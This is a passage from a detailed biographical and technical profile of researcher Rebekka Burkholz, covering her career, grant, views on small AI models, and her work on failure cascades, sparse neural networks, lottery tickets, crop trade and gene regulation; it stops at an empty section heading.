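# Rebekka Burkholz: research on networks, systemic risk and sparse deep learning

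## Career, funding and public views on AI

Rebekka Burkholz is a machine learning researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research centre in Saarbrücken and St. Ingbert, where she leads the Relational Machine Learning Group. She trained as a mathematician and physicist and wrote her doctorate on systemic risk, the risk that a local failure spreads to a large part of a system. She now works mostly on neural networks, the programs behind current AI, and on how to make them much smaller while keeping their accuracy. She treats both subjects as problems about networks.

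A network, in this sense, is a set of nodes with links between them: banks and the loans they make to each other, say, or countries and their grain exports. A neural network is a network that computes. Each of its nodes takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the nodes before it and passes on

y = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where φ is a fixed, simple function (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero) and b is an adjustable constant. The factors w₁, …, wₙ are the weights, one for each connection. Training means adjusting them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 nodes each already have a million weights between them. Pruning removes connections by setting their weights to zero, and the sparsity of a network is the share of its weights that are zero. Pruning 900,000 of that million gives a sparsity of 90 percent and leaves 100,000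 weights to store. Whether the network also runs faster depends on software and hardware that can skip the zeros.

### Education and posts

According to the CV on her website, Burkholz studied at TU Darmstadt from October 2006 to March 2011, earning bachelor's degrees in physics and mathematics and a master's in mathematics. She spent the academic year 2008–09 at Lund University in Sweden. She was then interested in differential equations, fluid dynamics and numerical analysis, and as late as June 2012 she gave a talk in Tokyo on a stochastic version of the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified model of how a nerve cell fires. Before moving to Zurich, she did internships in Frankfurt at d-fine, a consultancy, and at Deutsche Bank to learn about the financial industry.

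Burkholz did her doctorate at ETH Zurich from February 2013 to May 2016, as part of an ETH Risk Center project called ETH48. Her supervisor was Frank Schweitzer, who headed the university's Chair of Systems Design, and her co-supervisor was Hans J. Herrmann. She worked first on finance, and in 2014 she showed posters in Cambridge on risk diversification and on how regulating capital buffers affects systemic risk. By 2015 she was presenting work on food, and her thesis is titled *Systemic Risk: From Generic Models to Food Trade Networks*.

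This work won her two prizes. She received the CSF Best Contribution Award for a poster on cascades in the maize trade, which she presented in June 2015 at a conference on the world food system in Ascona, Switzerland. In a cascade, the failure of one node in a network causes others to fail. Her thesis as a whole won the Zurich Dissertation Prize in 2017. In 2019, her talk on approximating cascades in finite networks took second place for the best talk pitch at NetSci, the main conference of network science.

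Burkholz stayed with Schweitzer as a postdoctoral researcher from June 2016 to May 2017, and organized a workshop on cascade processes at the Risk Center in January 2017. She then changed fields, working with Joachim Buhmann at ETH's Institute for Machine Learning from June 2017 to January 2019. There she led an effort with cardiologists at the University Hospital Zurich to automate the diagnosis and prognosis of heart disease. In the summer of 2017 she visited Asuman Ozdaglar's group at MIT for a little over two weeks.

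From February 2019 to August 2021 she worked with John Quackenbush at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. She studied gene regulatory networks, maps of which proteins switch which genes on or off, mainly to learn more about cancer. CISPA hired her on a tenure track in 2021 and, according to its current profile of her, she received tenure in 2025. The Relational Machine Learning Lab announced her tenure in its *News* on 7 May 2025.

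### The research group

Burkholz's group aims to reduce several weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. CISPA's *Relational Machine Learning Group*, a description of the programme, lists these as heavy computation, the need for large amounts of data, sensitivity to settings that developers have to tune, and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make the model get it wrong. The group wants models that tolerate noise, adapt to changing surroundings and use expert knowledge where data are scarce. This approach suits biomedicine, where samples are often few but biologists already know a good deal about which molecules interact. The group, which calls itself the Relational Machine Learning Lab, is also interested in drug design and remains interested in international food trade.

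CISPA is a research centre, not a university, so the group's right to supervise students comes from Saarland University. Bachelor's and master's students there can write their theses with the group or work for it as paid interns, according to the Relational Machine Learning Lab's *Open positions*.

Burkholz's group has grown quickly, announcing eleven arrivals, not counting visitors, between October 2023 and March 2026. In an interview that CISPA published on her tenure, she said that she could no longer supervise as closely as she did with two or three doctoral candidates, or look at every detail before a deadline. She was also proud of having recruited an engineer who had worked on PyTorch, the software in which researchers develop most machine learning, after the two met at a friend's wedding. Such a hire matters for work on sparsity because a pruned network saves very little time without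 code that skips the zeros.

Most members work on sparse training or learning on graphs. Advait Gadhikar, who submitted a doctoral thesis in March 2026, has worked with Burkholz on random pruning before training and on how later pruning affects the signs of the weights. Tom Jacobs and Chao Zhou study how regularization, a penalty added to the training objective, steers a network towards sparse solutions. Celia Rubio-Madrigal works on graph neural networks, which handle data made of nodes and links by letting each node combine information from its neighbours. She describes her focus in *About me* as generalization, which is how well such a model performs on new data. She and Adarsh Jamadandi have studied rewiring, the deliberate adding and deleting of links in the data. Nimrah Mustafa and Burkholz have written about graph attention networks, in which each node learns how much to take from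 each neighbour. Another member, who joined in May 2025, works on optimization in games.

Burkholz's longest-running collaboration outside the group is with Quackenbush at Harvard. Jonas Fischer, a co-author since 2021, worked with him on a more recent paper about pruning models of gene regulation. According to the list Rubio-Madrigal keeps in *Publications*, more recent collaborators include Krikamol Muandet (two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations) and Mridula Singh. Yani Ioannou of the University of Calgary, who works on sparse training, visited for a week in October 2025.

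Burkholz's group is based at a centre for information security, but little of this work is security research in the usual sense, though that has begun to change. Two of the group's 2026 workshop papers are about systems of several AI agents, and one of them, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, presents a security framework. In autumn 2025 Burkholz planned to attend a seminar on the security and privacy of large language models at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science.

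### The SPARSE-ML grant

In September 2023 the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, awarded Burkholz a Starting Grant. The grant is worth 1.5 million euros over five years, according to CISPA's press release, *Artificial neural networks can be more efficient* (Michely, 2023). CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the project, SPARSE-ML, as *Cascade Processes for Sparse Machine Learning* (grant 101116395).

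The first argument for the project is cost. According to CISPA's *SPARSE-ML*, most of the successes of deep learning come from ever larger networks and massive data sets, which only a few laboratories can afford. Larger models also increase the computation needed by algorithms that aim to make them fairer, more resistant to attack or easier to interpret. Methods that need vast amounts of data are of little use in parts of biomedicine, economics and the natural sciences where nobody has that much data.

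Pruning deletes most of a large trained network's weights and can leave a small network that does about as well. The developer still has to pay to train the large one first, so only the later use of the model gets cheaper. "Simply pruning existing neural network architectures is not enough", Burkholz told Michely. The project therefore aims for networks that are small from an early stage, and it identifies two obstacles.

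One obstacle is identifying sparse structures that can be trained at all. A network may have enough connections to represent a solution but have them in places where training makes no progress. The other obstacle is "de novo optimization", which means training a small model from scratch. Large networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than they need to represent the solution. The extra weights make training easier because many more settings of the weights work and there are more ways to reach one. A network that starts without them tends to reach a worse solution under the same training procedure.

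SPARSE-ML aims to make up for the missing surplus through changes in areas such as initialization (the choice of weights before training starts), regularization, and reparameterization, which means writing each weight as a combination of other numbers, such as a product of two, so that the same training steps change it differently. The project plans to draw ideas for these changes from the mathematics of cascades. A node in a cascade fails once the load from its failed neighbours is high enough, much as a node in a neural network responds to the weighted sum of what its neighbours send. Burkholz regards neural networks as part of a wider class of cascade models. Towards the end of her doctorate, she found a way to calculate how such models behave on random graphs, which are networks whose links are drawn by chance. She told Michely that this insight could now help with the design of compressed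 neural networks.

In 2023 that last step was still a plan. A formula for how signals spread through a random network describes the network before training, but training changes the weights in ways that aren't random. One aim of the grant was to find out how far the formula still applies to the trained network.

The hoped-for benefits of compression go beyond saving money. Burkholz pointed Michely to earlier research in which compressed models generalized better to new domains, handled noise better and used data more efficiently. Michely cautions that a single model may not be able to have all these advantages at once, but adds that Burkholz hopes to combine at least some of them. The approach is to be tested in biomedicine.

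The ERC grant is the only grant the group names as its support. The group has also had contact with companies, but none of this amounts to a confirmed grant. In the tenure interview, Burkholz said that Apple Research had approached her with a project proposal and that she had held talks with an American startup at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Natalie Schluter of Apple Research visited the group in October 2025 to speak about languages with scarce data.

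### Public statements on AI

Burkholz's public comments on AI are mostly about who gets to build it. She said in the 2023 press release that academic research lacks the resources to keep up and that "it's mainly big corporations that can afford to do this at the moment". She wants wider access because the technology is changing how people live, so everyone should have a chance to contribute to it. The press release also expresses the hope that people will one day develop such models on ordinary users' devices.

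This argument is more about training models than using them. Anyone with a phone can already use a large model running in someone else's data centre, but contributing to the technology requires training models, which is the expensive part. Smaller models would not by themselves put a university on a level with a large company, because the company can adopt the cheaper methods too and spend the savings on something bigger. But they could lower the budget a university group needs to train something useful.

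By 2025 Burkholz was making the case more sharply. She told CISPA in the tenure interview that the dominant approach in machine learning is "as big as possible", and objected that it is very expensive, uses a great deal of energy and does not work on mobile devices. She wants to work with "minimal data and small models", which she said runs against the mainstream. She also said that training very large models on massive data sets is a different challenge from learning from small, noisy ones, where other kinds of knowledge have to make up for the limited data. The abstract of her April 2024 talk *Can Deep Learning Succeed at Small Scales?*, in the Relational Machine Learning Lab's *Outreach*, lists three approaches: making networks sparse early, building knowledge of a problem into the design of the network (with biomedical examples), and training graph neural networks better from scratch.

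Burkholz called it "totally impressive what has been achieved so far with gigantic models", but then raised the question of who can afford them. Her case for small models requires only that they be good enough, or better, for some problems, and she usually cites scientific problems with few data. A defender of scale can answer that the most capable systems are capable because they are large, and that a large model, once somebody has paid to train it, can be adapted to small data sets as well. Adaptation may well work for text and images, but this is less clear for measurements of gene activity, where there may be no comparable body of data to train the large model on. It also leaves users dependent on whoever owns the model.

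Burkholz has also been featured on several podcasts, most of them from CISPA. Theobald (2022) announced *Machine Learning with Dr. Rebekka Burkholz* as a conversation about machine learning in the diagnosis and treatment of disease, and about what would attract more women to research. Theobald (2024) listed the topics of the August 2024 episode, *#CISPA@ICML*, as the use of her physics background in AI and the effect AI may have on society. In June 2025 the German online broadcaster detektor.fm described its interview with her as being about democratizing deep learning and whether smaller models could reduce dependence on large technology companies and might even be better. The episode's title, "Demokratie statt Datenmonopol" (democracy instead of data monopoly), should not be taken as a quotation from Burkholz.

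On 2 October 2025, during the German Unity Day celebrations in Saarbrücken, she discussed the use of AI in emergencies with Christian Seel, Saarland's commissioner for civil protection and civil-military cooperation. The discussion's title was a question about whether AI in a crisis is real help or a "black box" risk (a black box is a system whose inner workings its users cannot inspect). In *Looking Back*, Theobald (2025) reports that the two explored opportunities and risks and that the audience joined in, but quotes neither speaker, so it is unclear which uses of AI in civil protection Burkholz would support.

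In the press release and the tenure interview, she takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on pausing AI development, and neither subject appears in the published descriptions of the podcasts, the talk and the panel. She prefers small models for reasons of cost, access, energy and scarce data, so this preference is not evidence of a view on either question.

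## Mathematical results on cascades and sparse neural networks

Most of Burkholz's theorems are about networks in which each node adds up what it receives from its neighbours and reacts to the total. In the cascade models of her doctorate, the reaction is failure. A node's load is the sum of what its failed neighbours pass on to it, and the node fails once this load reaches a fixed value, its threshold. In symbols, node i fails at step t + 1 if

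Σⱼ wⱼᵢ sⱼ(t) ≥ θᵢ,

where sⱼ(t) is 1 if node j has failed by step t and 0 otherwise, wⱼᵢ is the load that i receives when j fails, and θᵢ is the threshold of i. Failed nodes never recover.

In an example with four nodes in a chain, A–B–C–D, each node's load is the share of its neighbours that have failed. A node fails when its load reaches its threshold, which is 0.5 for B and D. A fails first. B then fails because one of its two neighbours has failed, and this raises C's load to 0.5. If C's threshold is 0.6, C does not fail and the cascade ends with two failures. If it is 0.5, C fails, and D fails because its only neighbour has failed, which brings the total to four. If the two thresholds for C are equally likely, the average cascade size is three, although a cascade of exactly three failures never occurs.

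### Cascade size distributions

The same thing happens in much larger networks, as Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer (2018) showed in *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks*. They derived exact formulas for the probability of every possible cascade size in two kinds of network: the complete network, where every node has a link to every other, and the star, where a central hub has a link to each of the other nodes and these have no further links. The thresholds are random and independent. Write F(x) for the probability that a threshold is at most x, and λ(k) for the load on each surviving node after k failures. In a complete network of N nodes, the probability that exactly k fail is

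P(k) = C(N, k) · (1 − F(λ(k)))^(N−k) · pₖ.

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes, the middle factor is the probability that all the others withstand the final load, and pₖ is the probability that the k chosen nodes cause each other to fail. The paper calculates pₖ from the values for smaller k.

Two linked nodes are enough to show the effect. Suppose each fails at the outset with probability F(0) = 0.1, and would fail after losing its neighbour with probability F(1) = 0.9. Then neither fails with probability 0.81, exactly one with probability 0.02, and both with probability 0.17. The average number of failures is 0.36, but with probability 0.98 either both nodes survive or both fail.

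For large networks the terms in the formula become numerically unmanageable, so the three researchers instead simulated 10,000 cascades at each network size. With normally distributed thresholds (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.4), cascade sizes still formed two separate peaks at ten million nodes, although theory for infinitely large networks suggests a single narrow peak. Making the thresholds more alike made the outcome harder to predict. In star networks, the two peaks arise because the hub either survives or fails and causes many other nodes to fail.

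However, complete networks and stars are extreme cases, and the paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that all real-world systems of up to a hundred million nodes need this correction. The breadth of the distribution depends on the network and the thresholds, and Burkholz later calculated both narrow and broad distributions for less regular networks.

### Averages on random graphs

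Burkholz and Schweitzer had already developed a calculation for more realistic networks in *A framework for cascade size calculations on random networks* (2017), but it gives only the average cascade size. In these networks, the number of nodes with one link, two links and so on is fixed, and the links are otherwise random. Short loops are rare when such a network is very large, so the surroundings of any node look like a tree, in which the node's neighbours are connected to each other only through it. The loads they pass on are therefore independent, and the calculation can combine their probability distributions to get the distribution of the total load.

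Suppose every node has three links, one node in ten fails at the outset, and all others have a threshold of 0.5, so that they fail after losing two of their three neighbours. Let π be the probability that a neighbour fails without help from the node in question. The neighbour must either fail at the outset or lose both its other neighbours, so

π = 0.1 + 0.9π²,

which gives π = 1/9. The node itself then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9(3π²(1 − π) + π³), or about 0.13, so the cascade adds three percentage points to the initial loss. If half the nodes fail at the outset, the only solution is π = 1, and the whole network fails.

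Burkholz and Schweitzer's version also handles loads that depend on the history of the cascade, which earlier methods of this type could not, such as those in a bundle of fibres where each breaking fibre passes its entire load to its intact neighbours. The calculation is exact for infinitely large random graphs and approximate for finite ones. It agreed closely with average cascade sizes from 500 simulated networks of 100,000 nodes each, and it usually took less than a minute, while simulations often took hours.

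An earlier form of this calculation produced the best-known policy result of Burkholz's doctorate. *How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk* (Burkholz, Garas and Schweitzer, 2015; published in *Physical Review E* in 2016) compared two ways for banks to spread risk. Under exposure diversification, a bank with k neighbours takes a loss of 1/k whenever one of them fails. Under damage diversification, a failing bank with k neighbours imposes a loss of 1/k on each. If a hub with 50 neighbours fails, a neighbour with only two links takes a loss of 0.5 under exposure diversification but 0.02 under damage diversification.

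Damage diversification gave smaller average cascades, except in a narrow range of thresholds where the network shifts from safety to collapse. In banking, damage diversification would correspond to a limit on how much debt each institution may take on. However, hubs always fail more often than less connected nodes under this rule, because each additional neighbour is another possible source of loss. A bank would therefore need some other reason to become a hub, such as higher profits in normal times.

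The comparison uses average cascade sizes, which can hide a second, much larger outcome. For star networks at least, Burkholz and colleagues used the 2018 formulas to show that the distribution of cascade sizes has a single peak under damage diversification, because the hub's failure does little harm to each of the other nodes.

### Full distributions by message passing

Message passing analyses a network one node at a time, using only the results from each node's neighbours. *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (Gleeson and Porter, 2017) reviews such methods for calculating the expected cascade size. *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions on finite trees* (Burkholz, 2018) shows how to calculate the whole distribution.

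On the chain A–B–C–D, the calculation starts at D and moves towards A. If C fails, the branch containing only D has one failure. If B fails, the branch C–D has two failures or none, each with probability one half. Including B makes the total three or one, and including A makes it four or two. Where several branches meet, the method combines their distributions as for a sum of independent numbers. The order of events makes this difficult, because a neighbour that fails because of a node must not also count as a cause of that node's failure. The method therefore keeps separate distributions for the cases in which the next node up has and has not already failed.

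This is exact on every finite tree. For a network with loops, Burkholz removes links until a tree remains and replaces each lost neighbour with an independent copy that fails with an estimated probability. This leaves out the tendency of nodes in a loop to fail together. On a test network of 543 nodes with some short loops, the approximation located the peaks of the distribution correctly but slightly underestimated its spread. This error is unsafe for risk analysis because too narrow a distribution tends to understate the probability of very large cascades.

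In *Cascade Size Distributions*, Burkholz and Quackenbush (2019) extended the method to epidemics in which each newly infected person has one chance to infect each contact, with a different probability for each link. In one of their examples, a group of three people with close contacts and a group of five with looser contacts are linked through one member of each. These two members have the same total exposure. Vaccinating the one in the larger group gives the smallest average outbreak, but vaccinating the one in the smaller group gives the lowest chance that three quarters or more of the people fall ill. The second choice is therefore better if hospital beds are the constraint.

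On random graphs, the approximation ran 68 to 485 times faster than drawing 10,000 sample cascades, a common number for estimating an average. On a network of 1.1 million YouTube users, it overestimated individual infection probabilities, so the researchers had to correct the average with 100 simulated cascades, and the method was less than twice as fast as sampling. The distribution was more concentrated on the YouTube network than on their small test tree.

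### Neural networks as cascades

For a whole layer at once, the formula for a neural network's nodes reads

h(l+1) = φ(W h(l) + b),

with h(l) for the outputs of layer l, W for the weights and b for the constants. Now let h record which nodes have failed, set b to minus the thresholds, and let φ return 1 for totals of zero or more and 0 otherwise. The formula becomes the threshold rule, with layers in place of time steps. Burkholz and Schweitzer had pointed out in 2017 that deep learning involves similar ways of distributing load, and their general update rule allows node states to be any real number. The two are not identical. Weights can be negative, they differ from layer to layer, and a node's output can fall as well as rise, whereas a failed node stays failed. But the same method applies, which is to follow the whole probability distribution of a signal from one step to the next.

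*Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (Burkholz and Dubatovka, 2018; published at NeurIPS in 2019) derives the exact distribution of the outputs of untrained networks of any width, for normally distributed weights with mean zero. The distribution depends on the inputs only through their lengths and the angles between them. Earlier theory had assumed infinitely wide layers, much as the tree-based calculation assumes infinitely large graphs.

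This exposed a weakness in the He initialization, the usual one for ReLUs, which are nodes that replace negative numbers with zero. It gives the weights a variance of 2/N in layers of N nodes, which keeps the average squared length of a signal constant but doesn't preserve angles. Two perpendicular inputs of length one start with a cosine similarity of 0. By the paper's formula, their average similarity in a wide network is about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. It continues towards 1, where the network can no longer distinguish the inputs.

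The cause is that a ReLU discards negative numbers. Burkholz and Dubatovka proposed starting from mirrored weights, an idea they took from earlier work on convolutional networks:

W = [ W₀  −W₀ ; −W₀  W₀ ].

If one node receives −3, its partner receives 3. The pair outputs 0 and 3, and the next layer can recover −3 by subtraction, so before training the network acts as a linear one. If W₀ is also orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, the network has perfect dynamical isometry. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, use this term when every singular value of the input-output Jacobian stays close to 1. A small change to the input, whatever its direction, then reaches the output without much stretching or shrinking. The same holds for the error signals that travel backwards during training.

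Burkholz and Dubatovka trained plain fully connected networks with one to ten hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Mirrored weights consistently beat the He initialization, whose accuracy fell in the deeper networks, and the orthogonal variant was the most reliable. The networks didn't use batch normalization, a common technique that rescales signals during training. The tests therefore isolate the effect of initialization, but they don't show how much mirrored weights would improve a modern training setup.

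### Lottery tickets and subset sums

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a randomly initialized network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again, repeating this several times. The remaining small networks reached about the same test accuracy as the original in about as many training steps. Frankle and Carbin generalized this finding as the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, the lottery ticket, that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, state a stronger version, in which the subnetwork can achieve "even better performance" than the full network.

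The strong form of the hypothesis holds that some subnetwork already performs well with its random initial weights, so it needs no training and only the mask has to be chosen. This is easier to study mathematically, because a proof doesn't have to track how the weights change during training. The proofs assume a target network that solves the task, and show that a larger random network, the source, contains a close copy of it.

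Suppose the target has a weight of 0.50, and the source has five random weights in its place: 0.81, −0.62, 0.27, 0.05 and −0.34. Pruning the last leaves four that sum to 0.51. Five numbers have 32 subsets and each further number doubles the count, so the smallest achievable error shrinks exponentially as numbers are added. George Lueker proved in 1998 that about C · log(1/min(ε, δ)) random numbers are enough for some subset to sum to within ε of a given target with probability at least 1 − δ, where C depends on how the numbers are distributed.

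Two nodes normally share only one connection, so the proofs add a layer that lets the signal travel between them through several middle nodes. Each path contributes the product of its two weights. To handle the ReLUs, the construction treats positive and negative signals separately, using the identity x = φ(x) − φ(−x), where φ is the ReLU. Most earlier proofs needed a source network twice as deep as the target because they added a layer for each target layer.

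Burkholz (2022), in *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth*, reduced this to one additional layer. Let the target be a fully connected network of depth L with at most n nodes per layer, weights and constants between −1 and 1, and inputs from a bounded region. Take a random source with the same activation functions (the functions φ), depth L + 1 and a width of order

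n · log( nL · log(1/δ) / min(δ, ε) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this source network contains a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε for every input in the region. A ten-layer target needs a source of 11 layers instead of 20. Only the first target layer needs two source layers, because there is only one copy of each input. After that, the construction builds several copies of each target node, and the subset sums for the next layer use these copies directly.

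The theorem has two main assumptions:

- **Initialization.** The source weights are uniform between −1 and 1, as are the constants in the first layer, while all other constants start at zero. Other distributions work if they contain a uniform part, and rescaling each layer covers the usual initializations.
- **Activation functions.** They must be continuous. In the first layer, φ must also look like two straight lines meeting at zero, with slopes m₊ and m₋ that do not add up to zero. ReLU and tanh qualify, but |x| does not, because φ(x) − φ(−x) is then always zero. Sigmoids, which are not zero at zero, need the mirrored weights from Burkholz's work with Dubatovka.

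Depth matters because a deeper target network can be smaller. A shallow ReLU network needs on the order of 1/ε weights to approximate x² to within ε, while a deep one needs only about log(1/ε). A proof that needs a source network twice as deep as the target loses part of this advantage.

Burkholz's *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (2022) extends the proof that lottery tickets exist to two designs common in image recognition. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and residual layers add their input back to their output. The theorem holds with high probability for almost any activation function, except those whose value at zero is not zero. The width it requires grows faster as the permitted error shrinks.

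With Laha, Mukherjee and Gotovos, Burkholz also proved that universal tickets exist. According to *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and colleagues, 2024), a large enough random network contains a single subnetwork that can approximate every function in a certain class, up to an affine transformation of its outputs (a weighted sum plus a constant). For instance, if a ticket's outputs were x, x² and x³, a weighted sum of them plus a constant could give any cubic polynomial. The theorem covers only particular families of functions, and each new function needs its own final weights.

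### What the existence proofs leave open

Burkholz's proof for general activation functions includes an algorithm that builds the ticket, but the algorithm needs the target's weights as input. Normally somebody has to train the target first, so the theorem saves no training, and finding a good mask from data alone is still the hard problem. Once the target is known, the search is quick. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) reports that solving all the subset sums took about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor for a target the size of ResNet-50, an image recognition network with 25 million weights.

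Natale and colleagues pointed out that earlier proofs also left open how small the ticket is. In the example above, four of the five random weights had to stay to imitate a single target weight. In general, the efficient constructions keep a fixed share of the source network, so the subnetwork is roughly as large as the source. This makes the ticket less appealing in practice, because it was supposed to be sparse.

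Their own theorem answers the question by requiring subsets of a fixed size k. For n random numbers, some subset of size k comes within ε of a given target, with at least a constant probability, if n is at least a constant times

log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. The reason is that n numbers have roughly 2^(n·H(k/n)) subsets of size k, and there must be enough of them to cover the possible targets. Since H is 1 at one half and about 0.08 at one hundredth, keeping 1 percent of the weights instead of half requires a source about 12 times as large, if one ignores the slow change in the logarithm. The ticket itself becomes only about four times smaller. Natale and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no cleverer argument of this kind can avoid the trade-off. Their analysis does not extend to structured pruning, which removes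 whole groups of weights.

Theorems since then have mostly extended the existence results to quantized weights, which can take only a limited set of values. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) uses number partitioning, the problem of splitting a list into two groups whose sums differ by a prescribed amount. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* then gave sharp bounds for both quantized and continuous weights. If the weights are whole numbers between −M and M, a subset can match the target exactly. In the paper's experiments, this took about 1.5 · log M random numbers per target weight.

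Neither result gives an efficient way to find a mask without a known target. Natale and colleagues wrote in 2024 that experiments suggested efficient algorithms exist but that nobody had proved it, and *Double-Scoring* (2026) still describes the search as computationally demanding and partly a matter of luck. One difficulty is deciding how many weights to keep in each layer. The existence theorems guarantee that a good combination exists but don't identify it. Two layers of a million weights each already allow about a trillion combinations, because each layer can keep any number of weights from zero to a million.

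## Studies of trade, molecular biology and heart disease

The theorems on cascades and pruning assume that the network and its rules are known. For the food trade or the genes in a tumour, researchers must infer the network from incomplete data, and they can seldom observe a shock or signal spreading through it. Burkholz's applied studies therefore combine measurement with modelling, and how reliable a result is depends a good deal on whether it was measured or modelled.

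### Crop trade

In *International crop trade networks*, Burkholz and Schweitzer (2019) used annual UN Food and Agriculture Organization figures for 176 countries from 1992 to 2013. The figures cover each country's production of maize, rice, soy and wheat and its exports to every other country. They used the smaller amount when the exporter and importer reported different ones, and defined a country's demand as its production plus imports minus exports.

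In the observed data, countries exported about 34 percent of the world's soy in 2013 but only 4 percent of its rice, and the five largest producers grew 89 percent of the soy and 52 percent of the wheat. The trade networks of all four crops became denser over the period. The number of countries taking part also grew, although it levelled off after about 2001 for maize, rice and wheat.

The cascades are simulated because annual figures don't show how a government reacts in the weeks after a bad harvest. In the model, a country with a shortage cuts its exports by the missing amount, or to zero if it exports less than that. All its customers lose the same share of what they bought from it, and then cut their own exports. The cascade ends when no country with a shortage has any exports left to cut.

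Suppose country A sells 20 tons to B and 10 tons to C, and then loses 15 tons of its harvest. A halves its exports, so B loses 10 tons and C loses 5. B had been selling 6 tons to D and now stops, which leaves B 4 tons short and D 6 tons short. C exports nothing, so it remains 5 tons short. These shortages add up to the original 15 tons because, under the model's equations, export cuts change which countries go short but not the total shortage.

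Burkholz and Schweitzer started a cascade in every country in turn, with two sizes of shock. One was a quarter of an average country's production, and the other was a quarter of the country's own production or demand, whichever was larger. Changes as large as the second shock made up more than 5 percent of all yearly changes in the data.

Many Asian and African countries were the most exposed. North Africa depends heavily on European wheat, southern Africa depends on American and Asian exporters, and shocks to rice in India or Thailand hit Africa especially hard. Some dependencies are hard to guess from direct trade. When South Africa loses maize, for example, the largest shortages appear in Japan and South America.

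The paper also concludes that the networks have become more prone to cascades. The data show the growth in trade links, but the main text gives cascade results only for 2013, so the conclusion depends largely on the argument that denser trade supports longer cascades. But denser trade can also spread a loss over more countries, which makes it easier for each to bear.

The model leaves out prices, national stocks and the possibility of eating rice when wheat is scarce. Burkholz and Schweitzer defend omitting prices by arguing that people buy almost as much staple food when it becomes more expensive. A bigger problem is that the data contain no record of such cascades, so the simulated ones could not be checked against real ones. The maps are best read as a stress test that shows where shortages would end up if every government put its own supply first.

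### Gene regulation and mutations in cancer

At Harvard the network itself was the unknown. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA near a gene and turn its activity up or down. Humans have some 1,600 of them, and the standard experiment for finding where they bind covers one factor at a time. Weighill, Ben Guebila and colleagues (2021), in *Gene Regulatory Network Inference as Relaxed Graph Matching*, inferred the links from cheaper data instead. Their method, OTTER, looks for a matrix W in which a large entry means that a factor probably regulates a gene. It has three inputs:

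- P records which factors interact with each other.
- C records how strongly the activity of each pair of genes is correlated across tumours.
- W₀ is a first guess, with a 1 wherever the DNA near a gene contains a short sequence that the factor is known to bind.

Factors that work together tend to regulate the same genes, so WWᵀ should resemble P. Genes whose activity rises and falls together tend to share factors, so WᵀW should resemble C. OTTER therefore minimizes

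f(W) = (1 − λ)/4 · ‖WWᵀ − P‖² + λ/4 · ‖WᵀW − C‖² + γ/2 · ‖W‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, λ sets the balance between the two comparisons, and γ corrects for noise.

This problem has many solutions. With one factor, one gene, P = C = 4 and γ = 0, both W = 2 and W = −2 fit perfectly, and with n factors there are at least 2ⁿ solutions. The team derived a formula for all of them, but it doesn't show which one is right. OTTER starts from a first guess, W₀, and improves it in small steps, stopping early to stay near W₀. An alternative algorithm, which picks the exact solution closest to W₀, did better than OTTER on artificial data with little noise but much worse on data from real tumours.

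Weighill and colleagues checked the predictions against ChIP-seq, an experiment that finds where a given protein binds to DNA. They tuned the method on breast and cervical cancer and held out liver cancer for testing. They scored the predictions by AUC, here the probability that a true link ranks above a false one, so random guessing gives 0.5. OTTER scored 0.660 on liver cancer, compared with 0.621 for PANDA, an established method that OTTER simplifies, and 0.598 for the first guess alone.

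The gain is modest, though it came on a tissue the team hadn't used for tuning. The liver check covered only 77 of the 1,636 factors, in lab-grown cells, and a protein can bind near a gene without regulating it. OTTER also can't identify whether a factor activates or suppresses a gene, because its inputs don't contain that information. Burkholz was listed last of seven authors, a position that often marks the senior researcher. The method is now part of netZoo, a collection of software for gene networks.

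Burkholz was also the second of four authors on a study of the order in which tumours acquire mutations. Doctors usually see a tumour only once, so they know which mutations it has but not which came first. In *Scaling up Continuous-Time Markov Chains Helps Resolve Underspecification*, Gotovos, Burkholz and colleagues (2021) proved that opposite orders can fit such data equally well. To address this, they included mutations that seem irrelevant. These accumulate over time, so their number serves as a "background clock" for how far a tumour has developed. A faster approximation made this practical, cutting the computation for 20 mutations from 121 minutes to 8 seconds. In 378 samples of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, extra copies of the gene EGFR tended to appear before point mutations in it. Earlier studies had reported opposite orders for alterations of two other genes, MDM2 and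 CDK4, but the team found no clear order in its larger analysis. Nobody knows the true order in these tumours, so the team could only check that its results stayed stable as it added mutations.

### Glycans

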